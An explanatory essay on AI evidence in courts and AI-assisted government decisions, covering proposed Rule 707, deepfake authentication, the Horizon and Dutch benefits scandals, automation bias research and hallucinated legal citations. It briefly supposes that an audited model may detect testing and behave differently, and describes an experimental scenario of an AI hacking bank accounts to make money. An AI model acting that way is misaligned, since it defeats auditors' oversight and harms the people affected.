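An ordinary witness in an American trial mostly describes what she saw or heard. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets an expert give an opinion, for example that a faulty brake caused a crash. The side that calls the expert must first show the judge that the opinion probably meets four conditions: (a) it will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a fact, (b) it rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and (d) it reliably applies them to the case. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert* (1993), judges have considered factors such as whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs.

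These conditions also apply to AI that an expert relies on. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, gave two examples in its papers for a May meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case, a federal court in Delaware excluded an expert's damages estimate because he could not explain how one program scored a patent's importance and had given equal weight to every factor in another, including the number of inventors. In *Matter of Weber*, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had asked it. When the New York court asked Copilot the same question repeatedly, it got a different figure each time.

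The gap appears when a party offers the output without an expert witness. Rule 702 governs testimony by a witness, and a program is not one. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, federal judge Jesse Furman (2026), gives the example of a facial recognition match reported by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party can also submit the output with a written certificate that it is authentic. Either way, according to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the party usually has to show only that the evidence is relevant and authentic, without a hearing on whether the tool is reliable.

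The rule against hearsay excludes many statements that people made outside court, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Furman's committee thinks the rule probably does not apply to AI, since nobody could cross-examine a program in any case. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin disagrees and looks to hearsay law to fill the gap. In his article's abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he warns that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Hearsay law would normally exclude that answer unless an exception applied, whereas a reliability test would admit it if the prosecution could show that ChatGPT was good at identifying perpetrators.

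### Proposed Rule 707

The committee chose a reliability test. Its first draft of a new Rule 707 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit it "only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702 (a)-(d)". The draft exempted basic scientific instruments such as thermometers and electronic scales. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) lists some conclusions the draft would have covered, such as a program's finding that two works in a copyright case are substantially similar, or its analysis of stock trading patterns to show what caused a loss.

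On 2 May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department voting against. Furman stressed that publication did not mean the rule should pass, because the committee wanted to learn from experts whether it was needed. The committee received more than 70 written comments during the comment period, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that judges would apply the higher standard to location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. According to the National Law Review, others worried that only wealthy litigants could afford the experts needed to analyse complex systems.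 The Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covers such evidence, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already using AI without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that Rule 707 should cover "computer-generated conclusions". Her wording addresses much of the objection that the rule is too broad. It would cover a program's finding that a claimant's bank deposits are undeclared wages, but not a printed list of the deposits. Roth also rejected the criticism that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, since the present rules already let them do so.

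In May 2026, the committee redrafted the rule, replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", meaning a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people define. The committee kept the four conditions and required reasonable notice to the other side. Proving reliability would ordinarily require an expert, but a court could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". The rule would not apply to facts so well established that a court can accept them without evidence.

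The redraft was different enough from the first version to need a new round of comment, but on 7 May the committee decided not to start one because it wanted technology experts to examine the text first. Experts did so in Boston on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts report that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". Overley wrote in November that the project has also stalled because of the burden on litigators and because technology changes faster than rules can be made. A rule that the committee approved would still have to pass the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, according to Mondaq.

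Definition is difficult, but that does not refute the case for the rule. If an expert must prove that her software works, it is hard to see why a party should avoid that burden by offering the software's output without her testimony.

### Testing in place of explanation

In a note to the redraft, the committee says a judge should check that the training data represent the population in the case and that someone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, what records it keeps, and whether another person could reproduce the output.

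The note argues that when nobody can explain a system, a court should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and prove, for example through validation studies, that it seldom errs. Good test results can therefore substitute for an account of how the system reached its answer, which someone concerned with institutional legibility would find hard to accept.

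In an article excerpted in the committee's papers, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that a proper explanation must reflect what the system did, make sense to the person who receives it, and contain enough detail to justify the result. No expert can give such an explanation of exactly how a generative model reached a finding. A court that insists on one will exclude the evidence, whereas a court that accepts testing instead may admit it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, so testing can be a good reason to rely on something unexplained. But unlike a patient who can stop taking aspirin after a bad reaction, a defendant can do little about a mistaken match after the verdict.

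Testing also leaves the opposing party with fewer ways to challenge the output at trial. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether opponents can meaningfully challenge evidence that passes the reliability test before a jury when there is no expert to cross-examine. The committee acknowledges the concern. Its note suggests that opponents could present their own data and experts, or show that the system has produced contradictory output. It also suggests that judges could warn jurors not to assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

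The opponent needs access to the system to do any of this. Many of the most capable forensic tools are proprietary, and their makers are reluctant to reveal error rates, training data or validation studies. If judges excluded the output of such tools instead of accepting vendors' own summaries of their tests, vendors would have a reason to disclose more.

### Fabricated evidence and the judges' survey

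A reliability test is meant for evidence that everyone knows a machine produced. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered recording or image that someone presents as genuine, so the dispute is over its authenticity. Under Rule 901, a party need only offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. A witness's testimony that a voice is her brother's will often be enough, even though a good imitation could fool her.

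The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) but has not published it for comment. Someone who claims that an item is a deepfake would first have to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI had fabricated it. If they did, the party offering the item would have to show that it was "more likely than not authentic", a higher standard than Rule 901 now sets. The first step would prevent a party from casting doubt on genuine videos simply by calling them fake.

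The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its drafts, believed that Rule 901(c) would have changed the results of two cases in the committee's minutes. In one, a New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated, and the dissenting opinion objected that the majority was making every party prove that its recordings were not fakes. In the other, a federal court in Virginia accepted a video on a witness's word despite a credible challenge.

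It is less clear whether courts need the rule yet. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges. Of the 931 who responded (about 45 per cent), 15, or 1.6 per cent, had encountered a claim that evidence was a deepfake. Among the judges who had not, 82 per cent said they would require some initial showing before looking into such a claim, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended. Furman said at the Boston hearing that courts had not seen many of the cases scholars predicted, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*.

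The survey counts challenges, so it leaves out any fake that nobody suspected. Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, told the hearing that she did not expect a scientific way of detecting AI-generated images in the future. A representative of Meta said that people already cannot tell the output of the newest models from authentic material. If they are right, a low number of challenges is weak evidence that there are few fakes. A party who cannot detect a fabrication may also be unable to produce the evidence that the draft rule's first step requires.

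### Ontario's duty to disclose

Ontario has chosen to start with disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general proposed rules for AI-generated evidence in civil cases. The writer, who served on the subcommittee that drafted the rules, supports them. The wording is under embargo until the attorney general approves it, but the committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, has advised judges to use the draft as a practical guide until then.

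A party offering AI-generated evidence might have to identify the system, explain how its developer trained it, supply the inputs and prompts, and show that the result is valid and reliable. Judges will not force a party to hand over prompts, because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which the law protects. But a judge who suspects that the prompts distorted the output may refuse to admit the output unless the party supplies them. Under this rule, the expert in *Matter of Weber* would also have risked having his output excluded, because he had forgotten his prompt.

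If a party's undisclosed use of AI is later discovered, the court presumes the evidence inadmissible. The party can rebut the presumption by showing that the evidence would help the court more than it would unfairly harm the other side. This gives parties a reason to disclose their use of AI, which a ban would not. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during the consultation that judges could deal with AI-generated evidence under the existing rules and legislation. They probably could in many cases, but they can't test a system unless they know someone has used it.

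### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission criticised it, leaving a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless the person who doubts it produces evidence that it was not.

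The Post Office's Horizon cases show the danger of presuming that a computer system works correctly. Horizon was accounting software, supplied by Fujitsu, with no AI in it. It reported shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran them, many of whom the Post Office had prosecuted itself. Defendants could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more information about the system before a jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant.

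In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause the kind of shortfalls that the Post Office had blamed on branch managers. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with the software. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

Reform of the presumption has moved more slowly. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence from software. It wanted to avoid new hurdles for routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. A similar problem of definition has delayed Rule 707.

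Horizon is a strong argument for requiring proof of reliability, but a very low average error rate would not have been enough. Its defenders could truthfully have cited one, because the system processed a vast number of transactions correctly. But prosecutors used it in the small number of cases where the accounts did not balance, and a bug was most likely to be the explanation in those cases.

### From an error rate to a single claim

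A similar problem arises whenever an agency uses a reliable tool to look for something rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of benefit claims are fraudulent and the agency buys a program that flags suspicious ones. The program catches 90 per cent of fraudulent claims (its *sensitivity*) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones (its *false-positive rate*). For 10,000 claims, the results would be as follows.

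| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All claims | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 claims the program flags, 90 are fraudulent, or about 15 per cent, so about 85 per cent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. The vendor could still accurately say that the program classifies 95 per cent of claims correctly, although a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99 per cent correctly.

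The figure is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest claims produces many false flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 1 per cent. If fraud were ten times as common, about two-thirds of the same program's flags would be right. A vendor that tested the program in an office with a lot of fraud could therefore report a much better result than the buyer would get, which is why, under the note to Rule 707, it matters whether the validation resembled the case at hand.

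A flag from this program is a good reason to open a file, because it raises the chance of fraud from 1 per cent to 15. Investigators who follow the flags will find far more fraud than if they choose files at random. But the chance of fraud is still only 15 per cent, and that figure describes flagged claimants as a group, so a flag alone is a very poor reason to stop someone's benefit. An investigator may learn within minutes that the suspicious deposits in one account were loans from a sister. The agency can use the error rate to decide how much checking a flag deserves, but not as a substitute for checking.

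### Whether the tool does better than the officials

Few agencies know how often their own officials are wrong, but the law professor Cary Coglianese argues that they should judge an AI tool by whether it would outperform their current way of making decisions. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai describe human decision-making as an algorithm of its own, with well-known faults such as fatigue, poor memory and bias.

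Whether the fraud flag is reliable enough depends on how it is used. It easily outperforms random selection in choosing which files to investigate. To decide who has committed fraud, it would have to outperform a caseworker who reads the file and speaks to the claimant. The flag picks out 495 of 9,900 honest people, and a caseworker would have to be very careless to accuse that many.

To apply the test to its drafting model, the agency could have a panel of experienced adjudicators decide a sample of old claims from the full files. It would then compare the caseworkers' original decisions and the model's with the panel's. It should count wrongly refused claims separately from wrongly paid ones, since a model could make fewer errors overall while wrongly refusing more sick people. The figures should also cover the whole process, including the caseworker who signs the drafts, because that is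 what the claimant will face.

Coglianese's test is fair to the technology and requires evidence where others rely on intuition, but the status quo it uses as a baseline may be bad for reasons the agency controls. An agency that gives caseworkers ten minutes a file will have a high error rate, which almost any model could beat. Comparing the model with caseworkers who have enough time would be more demanding, and would also show the agency whether to spend the money on staff instead.

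### The dossier, the trigger and deference to audit

Under current American law, courts would never see most of the evidence for such a comparison, because it falls outside the administrative record of any particular decision. Caputo proposes three changes that would bring the testing of AI systems into administrative law.

The first is a *Model and System Dossier*, which would extend the record to the AI behind a decision by documenting the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitored it, and which version was in use. In the benefit case, a tribunal could look up the version that summarised the claimant's file and see whether the agency had tested it on claims that depended on an old report from a specialist. The agency would write the dossier once and use it in thousands of cases, so it should add less to the scrutability tax than a new document for every claim.

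A dossier goes out of date when the software changes, and suppliers often update their models. Caputo's *material-model-change trigger* would specify when an update requires the agency to start a new process. Fixing a spelling error in the letters should not require one, but replacing the underlying model probably should. The overall error rate is a poor guide to which changes are material. If the old and new versions each get 97 per cent of claims right but make their mistakes on different claims, they will disagree on 6 per cent. At an agency with a million claims a year, up to 60,000 people would get a different answer even though the published accuracy had not changed. The agency would need to run both versions on the same files and count the results that differ.

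Under the last proposal, *deference to audit*, a court would be more willing to defer to an agency that had evaluated its AI tools in a way others could check. This would give agencies a reason to evaluate them. A *system audit* tests the system across many cases, so it can uncover a fault, such as the one-year rule, that no single appeal would reveal. Generalist judges would not have to assess the model themselves, but they would have to assess the audit, and they might check only its procedure, as Caputo thinks they often do now.

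Deference also makes a bad audit more harmful. The model may have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently, and an agency that chooses its own test cases can avoid the difficult ones. A court that deferred because of such an audit would stop the people best placed to expose an error from challenging it. Courts should therefore defer only on what the audit tested. A claimant whose illness did not appear in the test files should be able to argue that the results do not apply to her case.

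### Who can run the tests

Benefit files contain medical records, which the agency cannot give to outside researchers or publish as a test set. In a 2026 article in *PNAS*, Guha and colleagues examine who can test legal AI when the data are confidential and testing is costly. In the benefit case, the vendor has the technical skill but lacks the files and wants to sell the product. Claimants' lawyers have a strong incentive to find faults, but each sees only her own clients' papers. Academics can build tests from published judgments, but these tests would reveal little about how well the system handles a handwritten form or a bad scan of a hospital letter.

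In *institutional benchmarking*, a court or agency builds a test from its own closed cases and runs competing systems on it without releasing the records. It can reuse the test on each new version as long as it keeps the cases secret, because a developer who obtained them could train a model to do well on the test.

Most of the expense of testing is people's time. If an adjudicator needs three hours to decide a claim properly, a test of 1,000 claims takes 3,000 hours, and more if two adjudicators check each other. If an agency measured an error rate of 3 per cent in a test of that size, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was between about 2 and 4 per cent. It would know much less about small groups of claims. If 50 of the claims involved a rare illness and the model made no mistakes on them, the true error rate for that illness could still be as high as 6 per cent. A large national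 agency can afford to add more of these cases, but a county court or a small housing office cannot, and would have to share a test or rely on someone else's.

An agency that tests its own system has an interest in finding it reliable, because the agency may have spent years and a great deal of money buying it. An audit office or an independent regulator with legal access to the files would have less reason to be lenient, and a claimant's lawyer could trust its findings more readily.

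### Who answers for a reliable system

The main objection to admitting AI output because it has tested well is that reliable output still has no author. Suppose an independent auditor finds that the benefits model makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers, and the agency starts sending out the model's refusals without review. A claimant's refusal is probably correct, but nobody has exercised the power that the statute gives to an official, and a better test score would not change that.

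Defenders of testing can reply that the auditing body answers for the system. It is identifiable, must justify its approval to a legislature or a court, and can face consequences for approving a bad model. A caseworker cannot explain or remove the one-year rule, but an auditor could find it by examining a few thousand decisions and withdraw approval until the agency corrected the model. When the fault lies in the system, holding the auditor to account is more useful than questioning the caseworker who signed the letter.

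This answer explains the use of the system well, but it only partly explains the refusal. The auditor never saw the claimant's file and has no power to award her a benefit. It can explain why a 3 per cent error rate was acceptable, but not whether her refusal was one of the errors. If the agency could point to the auditor whenever a claimant complained, the audit would become another excuse of the kind Thompson described.

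The law could avoid this by holding the auditor responsible for the quality of the test and the decision to approve the model, and the agency responsible for choosing to use the model and for every refusal sent in its name. Testing would then make it harder for the agency to escape responsibility. An agency that uses a model with a known error rate of 3 per cent to refuse 100,000 claims should expect some of those refusals to be wrong. It cannot call the errors unforeseeable, and it has to provide in advance for officials with the time and power to decide those claims again.

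## Whether a human reviewer really decides

Officials with the time and power to help a claimant can do so only if they notice that her claim was wrongly refused. The case for adopting AI also depends on reviewers noticing errors, because a caseworker who can't find the errors in a draft adds little by reviewing and signing it. Most research on this question looks for automation bias, which includes both accepting a machine's wrong advice and overlooking a problem it didn't flag.

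### Experiments on following wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants made an identification, received advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer the AI had recommended. The rate was 9.0 per cent among the general public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets.

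These rates may be low partly because everyone had already given their own answer. A caseworker who opens a finished draft has no earlier view to compare it with. The experiment also tested only whether people follow wrong advice, a limit the paper acknowledges. When the benefits model leaves out the specialist's report, the caseworker sees no wrong statement to reject.

Studies also measure automation bias in different ways. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a parole experiment, measured it by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations. But people ought to agree with good recommendations, so frequent agreement could mean either bias or sensible reliance.

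The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A benefits office creates the same obstacle if it makes an AI draft easier to accept than to reject.

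Expertise may help, although the evidence is less direct. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work, and three others that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias.

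The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but the experts also knew more about the subject, so a comparison across studies can't separate knowledge from motivation. A caseworker with a daily quota may know the subject but have no incentive to review the advice properly.

There is little research on benefits staff themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in the main US food assistance programme, mentions a randomised trial of chatbot help for caseworkers. The chatbot could help caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate, but this does not show how well they would catch an inaccurate one.

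Early research studied automation that didn't involve AI. In aviation and monitoring tasks, operators overlooked problems that a system had failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Later experiments examined criminal justice. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave participants pretrial case files with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, in some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions.

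### Officials who defer selectively

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms in general or only when the advice fits what they already believe. In their experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

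In the first study, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second study, of 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the expert or the algorithm.

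The third study involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which broke shortly before the study, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, officials can learn to resist biased advice, but the study can't show how long the effect lasts.

Selective deference is hard to detect from an office's totals. Caseworkers might reject one draft in ten, which would suggest independent judgment, while almost never questioning refusals for one group of claimants. To detect this, an agency would have to compare how often caseworkers reject similar drafts for different groups.

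### A trial in a working court

The best evidence from real decisions comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either requires cash bail or releases the arrestee on a signed promise to return. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial that randomly selected the hearings at which the judge saw the scores and recommendation.

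The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases where the judge did not see it and in 75.5 per cent of the 948 cases where the judge did, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Even after seeing the recommendation, the judge departed from it about a quarter of the time. The share of arrestees who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 per cent without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it.

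It is hard to tell whether the tool improved these decisions, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. But random selection makes the two groups of arrestees alike on average, so each contains about the same proportion of people who would have behaved well on a signature. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, they must be imposing bail on fewer of them. The researchers could therefore compare the two error rates without knowing either one.

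The study found no significant change in the judge's error rate. Following the tool's recommendation every time would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. In this court, the judge avoided some of these errors by departing from the tool's advice.

The overall result may hide differences between groups of arrestees. Kosuke Imai and others analysed preliminary data from the same trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They found suggestive evidence that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The tool had no substantial effect on racial differences.

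Other courts also show limited deference. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores and concludes that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, but there is little evidence on when overriding them makes decisions better or worse.

Judges may have good reason to ignore such tools, which are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool separates people who reoffend from those who don't. On this measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

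Caseworkers reviewing a draft may not be as independent as judges who are given a score. The score adds a little to what a judge can learn from the file and from a hearing at which the arrestee may speak. The draft refusal already contains reasons, and the two-page summary replaces the file. An official who is good at resisting a score could still fail to notice that the summary leaves out a page of the file.

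### What a reviewer's catch rate means for claimants

To use invented figures, suppose the benefits model drafts 10,000 decisions and 5 per cent of them, or 500, are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all but catches only 30 per cent of the errors corrects 150 and signs the other 350. The agency could then truthfully say that an official had checked every decision, even though 350 were still wrong.

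The figure of 350 is also right only if the reviewer never wrongly changes a correct draft. If she wrongly changes 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct drafts, she adds 190 errors, and 540 wrong decisions go out instead of the 500 the model would have produced alone. At a catch rate of 30 per cent, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1.6 per cent of the correct drafts.

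Reviewing 10,000 drafts at ten minutes each also takes almost 1,700 hours, or about 11 hours for every error caught. An agency might do better to spend some of that time reading in full the claims where errors are most likely, if it can identify them.

Managers can't judge a reviewer by how often she rejects drafts. In the example where she spoils nothing, she rejects 150 of 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. A perfect reviewer would reject the same share if the model were wrong only 1.5 per cent of the time. To measure her catch rate, the agency could insert drafts with known errors and count how many she finds. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens.

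A better model could make review less effective and still leave claimants better off. If the model's error rate fell to 1 per cent, a reviewer would see only one bad draft in a hundred and might pay less attention. Even if she caught only a tenth of the errors, 90 wrong letters would go out instead of 350. This supports the view that an agency should rely more on tested systems than on signatures. But each of those 90 claimants would receive a letter implying that an official had considered her claim, when the official might only have signed the letter.

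### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority used a fraud-scoring algorithm on childcare-benefit claims for most of the 2010s. The self-learning model gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality, according to Cofone. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims did not know this.

A human therefore reviewed the file before the score could affect the family, as many laws require. But a reviewer who knows only that a file was flagged as suspicious has to guess what to look for, and may take an ordinary mistake, such as a missing signature, as confirmation. She also cannot discover that the score reflected nationality, however long she studies the file.

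The tax authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. It often demanded the whole subsidy back over small errors, so some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. The model was only part of the cause. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects, and the highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until 2019. Better review of the model's flags would have protected some of these families but not all.

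In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, although Rutte also led the next one. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each.

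When the cabinet resigned, the institution answered for what it had done at the highest political level, but mostly collectively and years after the parents had received the demands. Parents did not learn from the resignation who had put nationality into the model or why a reviewer had believed the score.

### Failures of checking in court

Courts provide a public record of failed checks because judges write about the invented citations they discover. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions from around the world. His count was 2,334 on 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 the previous December (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee,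 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The count does not show how often lawyers fail to check. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people who represent themselves. According to Charlotin's description of the database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, it generally covers only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without error.

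The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found only 117 in the fourth, though he may add more. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. If his explanation is right, the decline doesn't mean people check more carefully, since the models may produce fewer fakes for them to miss. The mistakes that remain may be harder to find. Hicks notes that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client, and searching for case names won't reveal those.

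A check must also be independent of the system that made the error. In the best-known American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had supplied. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of the 112 US federal judges who responded had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. In October 2025 two federal judges answered questions from Senator Charles Grassley, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and explained how their chambers had issued error-filled orders that they later withdrew.

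In New Jersey, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in a securities case. The intern had not told anyone, and the judge's policy, which he had given only orally, forbade using ChatGPT. An early draft went onto the public docket by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks. It stayed there for about three weeks, until defence lawyers pointed out the errors.

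The other order came from the Mississippi case about teaching diversity. Wingate (2025) explained that the law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that this draft too had gone onto the docket without final review. He called the cause "a lapse in human oversight". The defendants' lawyers found the errors, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it.

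Both judges say that no review took place. If so, the orders are weak evidence of how well a judge would spot an invented precedent, but they do show that a ruling can take effect under a judge's name before anyone has finished checking it. The lawyers who found the errors had a reason to look for them.

The two judges chose different remedies. Neals put in writing his ban on generative AI for research and drafting. Some judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach a printed copy of every case the draft cites. The printing requirement works even if a clerk hides the use of AI, because nobody can print a nonexistent case from a legal database. Neither judge's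 letter offers evidence of how well the new measures work, and a printed case may still not support the point the judge cites it for.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Despite this record, legislators keep relying on a human reviewer. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2026) calls the belief that human oversight is enough by itself the "myth of verification". Ben Green made the fullest case against that belief in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies.

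Green found that the policies took three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some required that officials keep the discretion to depart from its advice, and some required officials' involvement to be meaningful, though legal versions of that standard vary in strictness. He argued that all three assume reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones, an ability that people mostly lack. As a result, reviewers may override correct advice and accept incorrect advice.

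Green also thought that policies requiring human oversight could do harm. A government that promises oversight can defend a faulty system it should never have bought, and when the system fails, the promise makes the front-line official look responsible. He would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

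The Dane County trial is a partial counterexample, since the judge who departed from the advice did better than the advice alone. But it also supports Green's proposal, because nobody could have known that the judge's overrides were useful without an experiment, and few agencies run one before promising that a human will be in charge.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the *moral crumple zone*, in which the human operator nearest a failure takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

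One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Public accounts largely blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that the crew had to take over when the aircraft was hardest to fly.

A caseworker who has ten minutes per file is in a similar position. She didn't choose the model and can't see what the summary omits, but her name is on the refusal. If the agency disciplines her but keeps the same model and time limit, the next caseworker will make the same mistake. The intern in New Jersey fits the description less well, because the intern chose to use ChatGPT. Even so, the intern's conduct does not explain why an unreviewed draft reached the docket.

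Whether ordinary people assign blame as Elish feared depends on what they think the human decided. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. In the first, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

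The pattern reversed in a second experiment when the user had ordered the hacking, with average blame ratings of 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. In a third, the AI gave the order and a person carried it out, but participants still blamed the person more, at 87 against 57.

The last version is the closest to a caseworker signing a model's draft, and it suggests that people won't excuse her just because the idea came from a machine. The comparison is loose, though, because someone who hacks a bank knows it is a crime, while the caseworker believes the refusal is correct. None of the scenarios involved a reviewer who missed an error, so the study does not test Elish's idea directly.

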